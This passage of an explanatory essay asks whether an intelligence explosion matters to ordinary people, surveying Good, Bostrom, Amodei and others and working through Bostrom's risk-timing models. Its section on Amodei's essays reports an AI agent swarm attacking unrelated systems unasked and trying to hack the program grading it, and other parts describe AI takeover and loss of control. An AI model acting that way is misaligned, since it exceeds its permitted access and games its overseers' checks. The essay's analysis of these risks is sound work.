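# Why an intelligence explosion might matter to ordinary people, and the objections

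## What an intelligence explosion is, and what it means for it to matter

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking and early computers, introduced the idea in 1965. For decades it appeared mostly in science fiction, on internet forums and in a few areas of philosophy. It has since spread to AI companies and people who advise governments. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI and Anthropic, urge policymakers to start preparing for one.

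Very few people work at such companies or advise such governments. Everyone else can reasonably ask what an intelligence explosion has to do with them. The answer depends on what would grow so rapidly, what "matter" means, and five separate claims that are easy to confuse.

### Good's argument

Good (1965) made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

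An intelligence explosion requires the process to repeat, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*: the first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a reason to expect this. Suppose people design a machine that is better than people at designing machines. It can then design something more intelligent than anything people can design, and therefore more intelligent than itself, since people designed it. The same reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers adds the condition that each machine actually does what it is capable of. A disaster could prevent that, and so could someone's choice, whether from a lack of desire to continue or in a deliberate effort to stop the process.

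Even with the missing step put back, the argument shows less than Good thought, because each machine might be only very slightly better than the last. If the first machine improves on its maker by 10 percent, the next by 5 percent, and each later gain is half the one before, then every machine surpasses the one that built it, as the argument requires, but the total improvement never gets past about 21 percent. The argument also doesn't establish how long each step takes, and if each took thirty years, nobody would call it an explosion.

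People often quote Good's sentence about the last invention without its ending. Vinge (1993) quotes it in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*: the machine is the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers ends the quotation just before that condition. The first statement of the idea therefore included both the promise and the danger. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

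### The feedback loop

Chan and colleagues describe the modern version as a loop. AI systems get better and faster at AI research, which has much the same effect as hiring more researchers. The enlarged workforce then produces still better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Similar loops have existed for a long time. Better computer chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. This loop would differ in how much of the work the machines do. While people do most of the work, a better tool speeds up only part of it, and people still limit the overall pace. As AI takes over more of the work, each improvement speeds up more of the process that produces the next improvement.

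The feedback loop is faster for software than for hardware. A company can use an improved AI system in its own research almost at once, but it often has to wait years for factories to produce a better chip. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on an explosion driven by software advances alone.

Recursive self-improvement is the general name for AI systems building or improving their successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes it as something that AI agents, people, automated tests and computing equipment could carry out together. An intelligence explosion therefore does not require a single program to rewrite its own code overnight, but the improvements from one round must add to the capacity for the next. Using more AI in the laboratory does not guarantee that. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, but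 this does little to settle whether the improvements are building on each other. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that even real gains over a few generations need not lead to sustained acceleration.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates the possibilities with the first nuclear reactor, though he cautions that he is not arguing by analogy. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. If each neutron leads on average to less than one new neutron, the reaction dies out. In Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago in 1942, the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

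Yudkowsky calls the matching futures for AI the fizzle, the combustion and the explosion. In a fizzle, each improvement makes the next so much harder to find that the process stalls. In a combustion, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and people have some chance to react. In an explosion, AI reinvests its gains in itself quickly enough to outpace everything else. The outcome depends on how much one round of improvement adds to the next and how long a round takes. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that recent models have neglected it.

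Definitions of an intelligence explosion differ in how fast progress must be. For Chan and colleagues, advances that would otherwise take years must arrive in months or less. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) requires only exponential growth, meaning growth by a constant percentage. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that exponential growth is often too slow to count, since machine intelligence that doubled every two years would still need twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most theorists have meant faster growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. In some of their equations, ability becomes infinite on a definite date, a point mathematicians call a singularity, though Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Chan and colleagues' definition is the useful one for people outside the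 field, because it compares the speed of AI progress with the time everybody else has to adjust.

### What it is not

People often confuse "intelligence explosion" with several related terms. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a level of ability at which AI can do about the full range of human intellectual work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets that level at the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) calls AGI a family of related concepts, and one of the definitions it lists is the ability to automate nearly all of AI research. Under that definition, AGI and the start of the feedback loop would be almost the same event, which explains some of the confusion.

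Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Genewein and colleagues define it more strictly, as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to work on a single problem. They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: making existing systems bigger, finding new designs, combining large numbers of AI agents into collectives, and recursive improvement. Superintelligence could therefore arrive through one of the first three routes, without an intelligence explosion. An explosion could also fizzle out before producing superintelligence.

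"Transformative AI" is defined by its effects rather than its level of ability. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. An AI system could qualify by speeding up science enormously, even if it remained worse than people at most other things. This is a high bar. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the industrial revolution changed them much more than the Black Death or the two world wars did.

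Progress can be very fast without an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient programs together cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. If costs kept falling fourfold a year for ten years, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost a little under a thousand dollars. That would change many lives, even though costs fell by the same percentage every year. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, makes a similar point about ability, that machines could overtake people at one task after another, up to the hardest, with no explosion at any stage. Anyone who says an intelligence explosion matters therefore has to show what it would add to the effects of fast, steady progress.

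### Four senses of "matter"

In this report, an ordinary person is someone who does not build AI, own a notable share of it or decide policy on it. That covers nearly everyone, including people whose pension funds hold some technology shares.

To say that an intelligence explosion matters to such a person could mean any of four things:

- She has a stake in it, if it makes a difference to how her life goes. She need not know about it.
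- She has a reason to pay attention, if there is something to learn and learning it is worth her time.
- She has a reason to worry, if a bad outcome is likely enough and bad enough for fear to be a fitting response.
- She has a reason to act, if she can do something, at a cost she can bear, that improves the outcome or her own chances in it.

People can have a large stake in an event without having a reason to pay attention to it, and they can have a reason to pay attention even if they can't affect the outcome. Suppose an asteroid will destroy all life on Earth next year, and nobody can deflect it or shelter from it. Everyone alive has about as large a stake in that asteroid as a person can have in anything. If no astronomer has spotted it, nobody has a reason to pay attention, because as far as anyone can tell next year will be like any other. Once astronomers announce it, people do have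 a reason to listen. They may want to leave their jobs and call their brothers. Calling would be a sensible response, and it would be odd to tell them that their fear was a mistake. But they still have no reason to join a campaign for asteroid defence, because it couldn't change the impact or anyone's chances of surviving it.

People can also have a large stake in an explosion without having anything to worry about. Someone who was certain that it would go well and bring cures for diseases she expects to get would have such a stake, and perhaps a reason to follow the news.

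So the size of the stakes cannot settle the question by itself. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases among the possible benefits of a singularity and the end of the human race among the dangers. He concludes that even if the chance of a singularity is small, "we would do well" to consider how one might unfold and whether anyone can steer it towards a good result. This is a reason to think about a singularity, and whether to act depends on what that thinking reveals. It also leaves open who "we" are. Humanity may well have a reason to think about the matter, but a few thousand specialists might do all the thinking that is needed. More argument is needed to show that any particular person outside the field has a reason to think about it too.

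### The argument in five premises

Here is that further argument, with its parts separated so that a critic can say which one fails.

1. An intelligence explosion would change the survival, health, income and political standing of nearly everyone.
2. The explosion, or the way it goes, makes a difference that slower AI progress would not make.
3. It is likely enough to count.
4. It is near enough to count.
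5. Ordinary people can grasp it and can affect it.

Therefore ordinary people have reason to give it some of their concern now.

The conclusion is modest, because a person can have "some" concern about an intelligence explosion and still be more concerned about the rent, a sick parent or the climate. Reading about it on an occasional evening and asking a candidate about it at election time could be enough.

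The first premise gives people a stake, and the second ties that stake to the explosion in particular. If the second were false, people might still have every reason to care about powerful AI, but no reason to care whether it arrived through a feedback loop. Probability and nearness make a possible stake worth attention today. The fifth premise distinguishes AI from the asteroid. Without it, people could have reason to pay attention, and even to worry, but no reason to act.

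People often object that the idea is too speculative, too distant or too abstract. These are different objections, and answering one does little to answer the others.

Someone who calls an explosion too speculative denies premise 3. Thorstad gives a leading academic version of this objection. He attacks the hypothesis that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. He argues that this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which its defenders have not supplied. That demand is fair, but the hypothesis is much stronger than the claim that years of progress will be squeezed into months. A reader could agree with Thorstad and still think the lesser event likely enough to plan for.

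The "too distant" objection disputes premise 4. Its best-known expression comes from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, whom Karnofsky quotes as comparing work against evil AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars. Ng put the danger hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away. He also said it was so far off that he did not know how to work on it productively, which is an objection to premise 5. These two claims need separate answers, because how far away a danger is doesn't settle whether people can do anything useful about it.

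The objection that an intelligence explosion is too abstract also applies to premise 5. One part of the objection is that people cannot picture such an event. Good himself wrote that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way", so it seems unreasonable to expect a busy person to imagine it. The other part is that even someone who understood it perfectly could do nothing about it.

None of these three complaints is about the first two premises, but some people dispute those too. Genewein and colleagues take seriously the view that AGI may be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone and slow enough for societies to adapt. If that is true even of AI that has rapidly improved itself, premise 1 is doubtful. And anyone who expects steady progress to bring the same benefits and dangers a few years later has little reason to accept premise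 2.

### Two people to test it on

The phrase "nearly everyone" makes it easy to overlook that an argument can hold for people on average and fail for the person listening to it. Using two invented people as examples makes this harder to overlook.

Dana is a 30-year-old care worker who helps people wash, dress and eat in their own homes. She rents her flat, lives on hourly wages and owns no shares. Most of her work is physical, and her clients generally want a human to do it. She could easily be alive in the 2070s.

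Walter is 75 and retired, so he has no job to lose to a machine. He lives on a state pension and a small workplace pension, partly invested in stock market funds. He has a heart condition and can hope for another ten years or so, perhaps more. A medical advance in 2030 could help him a great deal, but the same advance in 2050 would almost certainly come too late for him. He has a granddaughter, so some of what happens after his death matters to him too.

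Neither Dana nor Walter has ever worked in AI, and both vote. If an intelligence explosion came in 2045, Dana would be 49 and Walter 94.

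## How writers on self-improving AI have described what is at stake

People who write about an intelligence explosion disagree about who stands to gain or lose by it. Some name the human species, some all the generations that might follow, some a country, and some the people alive today. Each description relies on something readers must already care about. For example, someone who is unmoved by people in the year 3000 may still care a good deal about her own next ten years.

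### The human species

Good opened his 1965 paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He offered little argument for it, but Barrat reconstructs his likely reasoning in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good had seen computers help win the war, and by the 1960s he thought that people could not think well enough on their own to deal with the nuclear arms race and similar problems, so the danger lay in not having the machine.

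Someone had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". At that value, a project costing a hundred million pounds would break even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. But Good also wrote that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might make the human race redundant. This uncertainty undermines most of the calculation, because an enormous value that could be positive or negative is a reason to find out which it is rather than to hurry.

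Good later became more pessimistic. In 1998, aged 82, he wrote a biographical note for a computing award, a copy of which Barrat got from Good's former assistant. In it Good suspected that the word "survival" in his famous sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover. Good thought the stakes were very large, but he held at different times that humanity would die without the machine and that it would die because of it.

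Vinge was gloomier from the start. In 1993 he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and wrote that "shortly after, the human era will be ended." He argued by analogy with evolution. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, and a faster mind would outpace people in the same way. He used people's treatment of animals as a guide to what would happen to us. He thought extinction was possible, but not the scariest possibility. He also thought immortality was possible, though he worried that a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop".

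Vinge offers less guidance on what to do. He believed that better machines gave such a strong competitive advantage that a law against them would only ensure that someone else got them first. He thought people could still influence the starting conditions, as a small push can start an avalanche, but admitted that the right push might not be clear. His one remark about ordinary working life was that, before the singularity, he expected automation to take over "higher and higher level jobs", leaving the truly productive work to an ever smaller elite. He mentioned this as a sign that the singularity was approaching and did not discuss how everyone else would earn a living.

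Eliezer Yudkowsky explained how an AI could kill people without malice. *But why would the AI kill us?* quotes his best-known line, from 2008: "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". An AI indifferent to people would still have uses for the energy and matter in living things. At that time Yudkowsky gave comparable weight to the possibility that AI would protect humanity from other catastrophes. By 2025 his emphasis had changed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares predict that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They argue that because developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, they can't choose exactly what a system will end up pursuing, and that people would survive very few of the possible results. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to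 stop the work by international agreement.

This gives Dana a reason for concern even if she doesn't care about posterity or her country, as long as she wants to go on living. The strength of that reason depends on how likely she thinks the prediction is, and a reader who puts the chance at 2 percent has much less reason for concern than one who finds it nearly certain. The prediction is about superintelligence, however it arrives, so it supports premise 1 of the argument far more than premise 2.

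### All future generations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom ended *Superintelligence* (2014) by calling the reduction of existential risk "our principal moral priority", at least "from an impersonal and secular perspective". An existential risk is a danger of human extinction or permanent ruin. An impersonal perspective counts everyone who might ever live, and Bostrom estimated that the reachable universe could support at least 10^58 human lives, most of them run on computers. The eight billion people alive today are less than one part in 10^48 of that total. If all those possible lives count, even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing them outweighs nearly anything else a person could do.

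Many people don't think they owe anything to people who may never exist, so they would discount nearly all of that number. But the argument also concerns people alive now. Bostrom also compared humanity facing an intelligence explosion to small children playing with a bomb, which would kill the children as well as prevent them from having descendants.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that how fast to pursue risky technologies depends on whose interests count. Anyone who considers only people who exist now, he wrote, has more reason to rush ahead, since almost all of them will otherwise be dead within a century. He made this point only in passing, but in 2026 he devoted a whole calculation to when it would be best for people now alive to launch a superintelligence. This was a large change of emphasis, though it did not require him to abandon his earlier ethics.

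Karnofsky made a related case for a wider audience in his 2021 essay series, *The Most Important Century*. He argued that AI could bring about a far-future world within decades by automating science and technology. If a civilisation that later spread across the galaxy took its lasting shape in that period, people alive now would influence vastly more lives than any earlier generation. He ended with a "call to vigilance" instead of a call to action, because he wasn't sure which actions would help and which would do harm.

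Vigilance takes little effort, and Dana could manage it. But a century can be the most important in history without being especially good or bad for the people living in it. The century in which people first planted crops was probably important in this sense, and most people alive then can't have noticed anything.

### The nation

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, titled one chapter "The Free World Must Prevail". He expected automated researchers to make about a decade of progress in AI methods in a year or less. He thought a country with even a short lead could then acquire weapons its rivals could not counter. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of a few decades destroyed a large Iraqi army and suffered few casualties. He concluded that the United States had to stay ahead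 of China and protect its laboratories from spies.

If Aschenbrenner is right, an intelligence explosion would reach ordinary households through war and political freedom. But a reader in Kenya or Brazil belongs to neither side of the contest he describes, and learns only that someone else will win. His advice is for governments and companies. He thought that perhaps a few hundred people understood what was coming.

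People who view the stake as a race between nations see delay itself as the danger. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, reports that President Trump rejected a proposal to slow AI development in September 2026 on the grounds that it would give China a competitive advantage. Two days after the proposal appeared, Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy".

### People now alive

The proposal came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had become known for describing AI's benefits. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) predicted a "compressed 21st century", in which AI would produce fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. Amodei did not expect this to happen immediately, because experiments and clinical trials take time however clever the researchers are. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he explained that he had been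 describing a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks, and had wanted to give people "something inspiring to fight for".

Of these descriptions, the essay's is the most relevant to Walter, because a heart treatment that would otherwise arrive in 2070 might arrive in time for him. But the essay describes what could happen if the dangers were overcome, so it isn't a forecast of his chances.

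Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was more reassuring about daily life. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) he wrote that the takeoff had already started, and that in the 2030s people "will still love their families" and swim in lakes. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but also expected the world to get richer so quickly that governments could consider policies they could never afford before. That comes close to Dana's situation, although somebody would still have to win the vote to adopt those policies.

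In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, published a lecture he had given at Oxford, in which he said that AI might be able to build its own successor within two years. He said that one could construct plausible scenarios in which AI kills "every single person on the planet", and also that building it was one of the best ways for the species to advance. He also described using AI in his own family life. In 2023 he asked an AI system what to feed his baby, in 2024 he used one to help him understand how children had changed his marriage, and in August 2025 one persuaded him to go back to therapy.

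These are useful examples of AI reaching a household, but they all come from existing systems. When Clark turns to self-improving AI, he talks about transforming "the economy and the broader world" and stops giving household examples. He urges listeners to "explore the future" by using the technology and thinking about where it leads. That is part of his job, but Dana would have to do it after her last client.

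### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay that combined AI's promise for individuals with a warning. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), which quotes The New York Times, the 3,800-word essay appeared days after an Anthropic employee resigned over the technology's safety.

Amodei (2026) begins *We Must Pace the Frontier* with his father's illness and his own. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He still believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But in the few months before writing, he had become convinced that companies must slow how quickly they make AI more capable so that safety work could keep up.

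One of the two things that convinced him was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. He says this self-improvement is starting across the industry, including at his own company, and warns that it could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems.

The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computer systems without being asked to, even though those systems had nothing to do with their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the swarm tried to hack into the program that was grading its work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal. Amodei thinks it would be a mistake to treat this as one company's failure, since similar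 but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

He imagines a swarm that behaves as badly as the one in that incident but is much more capable. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If AI became still more powerful without better safeguards, the damage would keep rising.

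This is far more specific than "the human era will be ended". It has a mechanism, a date and a price, which gives readers something to argue with, and it doesn't require a superintelligence or an AI that wants to kill anybody. It assumes that AI will become more capable without behaving much better, and that the people defending computer networks will gain less from better AI than the swarm will. Amodei gives some reason to doubt the second assumption when he writes, in his November sequel, that well-built AI is likely to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI.

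The price of five hundred billion dollars is also smaller than it sounds, at about sixty dollars for each person alive. An outage that stopped wages, pensions or pharmacies for weeks could seriously hurt Dana or Walter, and so could the larger damage that Amodei expects to follow. Neither of them can judge from a dollar total how likely such harm is.

He proposes three steps, none of which requires halting the training of new models. First, each leading AI company would give independent evaluators employee-level access, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

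Amodei says that slowing AI development made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. Models were then too weak to show the behaviour that worries him now, and he compares studying them for it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show it, and he believes that spending another year or two on the problem could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

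The story about his father makes this harder to accept. If a cure came a few years too late for him, delaying medical progress by a year or two would make cures come too late for other people's fathers, and possibly for Walter. One reply is that slower improvement in AI need not delay medicine by the same amount, because researchers can keep using the models they already have. Another is that a catastrophe would take away the cures too. Whether the delay is justified depends on how much danger each year of it removes and how many people die waiting.

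Amodei reached this position in stages. His 2024 essay was about the benefits of AI. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he turned to the risks and called the arrival of powerful AI "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Then, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In the September essay, he calls for AI to slow down as well as for politics to speed up. Altman's position also changed, and fifteen months after *The Gentle Singularity* he replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

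In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and of the societies that govern it. He rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. For an ordinary reader this may be the most important claim in either essay, because nobody could reduce a fixed risk. But the choices he describes, such as how carefully to train a model and when to hold it back, belong to developers and regulators, and the reader can influence them only by voting. He also argues that a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first, a milder form of Aschenbrenner's worry.

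Critics have raised several objections to Amodei's essays. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere, but points out that he was not worried enough to postpone selling shares in Anthropic to the public. Karpf thinks all the proposals would benefit the company, and that evaluators without government authority would end up working for the industry they were supposed to check. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, complains that Amodei never says who he would explain what he learned to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

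The sharpest complaint is that the remedy is too weak for the danger. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared the September plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the only safe choice is to stop. After the November essay, he revised the 50 to 85. In that essay, Anthropic promised that for the first 14 days after training each new frontier model, it would not use that model for research on making later ones more capable. Fourteen days is between 4 and 8 percent of the six to twelve months in which Amodei feared an internet takeover. He did call the promise a first small step and an experiment, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had also delayed some training. Still,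 a reader would think the danger smaller judging by the size of that step than by Amodei's description.

### Unborn people, gains and households

The table compares the main descriptions by what they require of a reader and what they tell her.

| Description | Needs concern for unborn people? | Gains as well as losses? | How would it reach a household? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | No | Both | Through survival or extinction |
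| Vinge, 1993 | No | Both | Extinction, with a remark on jobs |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | No | Almost entirely losses | Everyone dies |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Yes, for most of its force | Both | Mainly through extinction |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Yes, for most of its force | Both | Largely left open |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | No | Both | War and loss of freedom |
| Amodei, 2024 | No | Mostly gains | New treatments |
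| Altman, 2025 | No | Mostly gains | Lost jobs, greater wealth |
| Clark, 2026 | No | Both | Examples from existing AI |
| Amodei, September 2026 | No | Both | New treatments, damage to the internet |

In all but two rows of the table, the writers appeal to things that most people already want, such as staying alive, staying free and getting well. People sometimes dismiss the whole subject as a concern for those who worry about the distant future, but that fairly describes only the other two rows.

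An intelligence explosion might bring benefits as well as harm, so delaying it could leave some people worse off. Walter, for example, might miss a cure, so he and his granddaughter could reasonably disagree about whether to delay it.

The last column is the weakest. Extinction would reach every household at once, so its effect on ordinary people needs no explanation. For anything less, these writers mostly stop at the discovery of a cure or the growth of the economy. Walter would also need a treatment to get through trials and approval, and someone to pay for it, while he is still well enough to benefit. Dana would need some of the new wealth to reach her through her wages or through what the government does for people like her. Good went a little further than most in 1962, in a chapter that Barrat quotes, when he predicted unemployment caused by "the efficiency of low-grade robots" and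 overpopulation caused by the end of disease.

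## Survival and health: what people now alive stand to gain or lose

Death and disease are the stakes that people most plainly share. Dana and Walter differ in what they earn and own, but both can fall ill and both will die. A chance of dying sooner and a chance of dying later can also be compared directly, in years of life, whereas nobody has a good way to weigh a cure for dementia against a loss of political freedom. A few writers have therefore tried to calculate how much risk the prospect of a longer life would justify.

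### Routes to an early death and to a longer life

The most discussed route to mass death is losing control of AI systems whose goals nobody intended. This could begin without an attack. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that firms letting AI make their decisions would outcompete firms that keep slower humans in charge. People might hand over control gradually and then be unable to take it back. Extinction could follow immediately or much later.

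Engineered pathogens and war could kill people sooner, because neither requires a superintelligence. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that specialised AI could let many more people make new and deadlier biological weapons. It could also raise the stakes between rival states enough to start a major war. Either might kill a large part of humanity without killing everyone.

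AI could lengthen lives by speeding up medical progress. Besides the cures Amodei hopes for, it might find treatments that restore old bodies to youthful health. These would save far more lives than a cure for any one disease, since most people who die today die of age-related conditions. Like Amodei, Bostrom expects clinical trials to take time, so he doubts that AI just short of human level would lower death rates quickly.

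### Bostrom's risky operation

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom stresses this figure because it means that doing without superintelligence isn't safe either. He compares building it to heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as other writers had. A patient with badly blocked arteries may die during the operation, but without it she will die a little later. Whether she should have it depends on how dangerous it is, how much life it would add and whether a better surgeon might soon become available.

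Bostrom takes a person-affecting view here, which counts only people who exist now. In his simplest model, people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, roughly the difference between world life expectancy at birth and the median age. He then supposes that a successful superintelligence would permanently lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. In rich countries, about 0.07 percent of such people die each year, and at that rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average.

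Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years with a launch and 40 years without one. Launching gives a longer expected life whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The general version of the condition is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years make m₀ 1/40 and m₁ 1/1,400. If life after success were also twice as good, the threshold would rise to 98.6 percent. The number of years gained matters much more. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, and left quality of life unchanged, the threshold would drop to 33 percent.

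Bostrom's simple model shows that, given its assumptions, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy at any risk up to 97 percent. When readers took that figure as an acceptable risk, he replied that he had not offered it as one, and that the model shows only the effect on life expectancy. It ignores who gets the gains and whether people value their thousandth year as much as their next one. He also said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though he thinks its implications are worth working out. For simplicity, he treats the launch as a single event, but he grants that superintelligence may arrive gradually.

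### Waiting for a safer launch

A patient can also postpone an operation until it is safer. In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk by a constant percentage every year while people keep dying at the usual rate. Waiting another year makes sense as long as it lowers the risk by more than the chance of dying from ordinary causes that year.

Take a risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers it by about 2 percentage points. In the model 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and a launch would have saved four-fifths of them, so waiting also costs about 2 points. The gain and the cost nearly balance, and the best wait is only eight months. In general, the best waiting time in years is:

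t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the initial risk and r is the rate at which it falls (about 0.105 for a fall of 10 percent a year). If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 50%, with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
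| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Without discounting, the longest waits for superintelligence are justified when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. People gain little by waiting if progress is very slow, and they don't need to wait long if it is very fast.

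The last column adds a discount rate, which means people care less about a year of life the further off it is. At 3 percent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as this year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 present years and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so the threshold falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. The 97 percent figure therefore depends heavily on Dana caring as much about the year 3000 as about next year.

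The waiting times also rest on a simplification that overstates how many people would die during a delay. The model uses a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year because that gives people an average of 40 more years. But 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. Real death rates are low for most of life and climb steeply towards the end, so about a third as many people would die during a few years of waiting as the model implies. With the real rate in Bostrom's formula, the eight-month wait becomes about eleven years, or somewhat less if we account for today's population ageing in the meantime.

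In Bostrom's more detailed models, the pace of safety research varies. He expects it to jump once AGI exists, because researchers will be able to test the real system and use it to help them, and then to slow as they run out of easy problems. He therefore concludes that it is best to build the system quickly and then pause before its full release, typically for some months or a few years.

Going fast is the easier part of that advice. Someone also has to be able to stop at the critical moment, but Bostrom himself writes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals. He lists many ways a longer pause imposed by governments could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret programmes or becoming a permanent ban.

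Bostrom also writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his thinking about AI, calls the restriction to people now alive "a kind of deniability clause". He complains that it lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then disown the recommendation. That criticism is a little harsh, since the paper states its limits so often. But a slogan about going fast will reach more people than the caveats, and Bostrom has left the matching analysis of future generations' interests to later work that he may never do.

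### A modest gain at 30 and at 75

Dana can use the simple model without believing in 1,400-year lives. Suppose success would add just ten years to anyone's life. Dana is 30 and can expect about 50 more years, so launching would raise her life expectancy if the risk of universal death were below 1 − 50/60, or about 17 percent. Walter is 75 and has about 12 years left, so his threshold is 1 − 12/22, or about 45 percent. This example uses Bostrom's method but not his figures.

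| Years that success would add | Dana's threshold | Walter's threshold |
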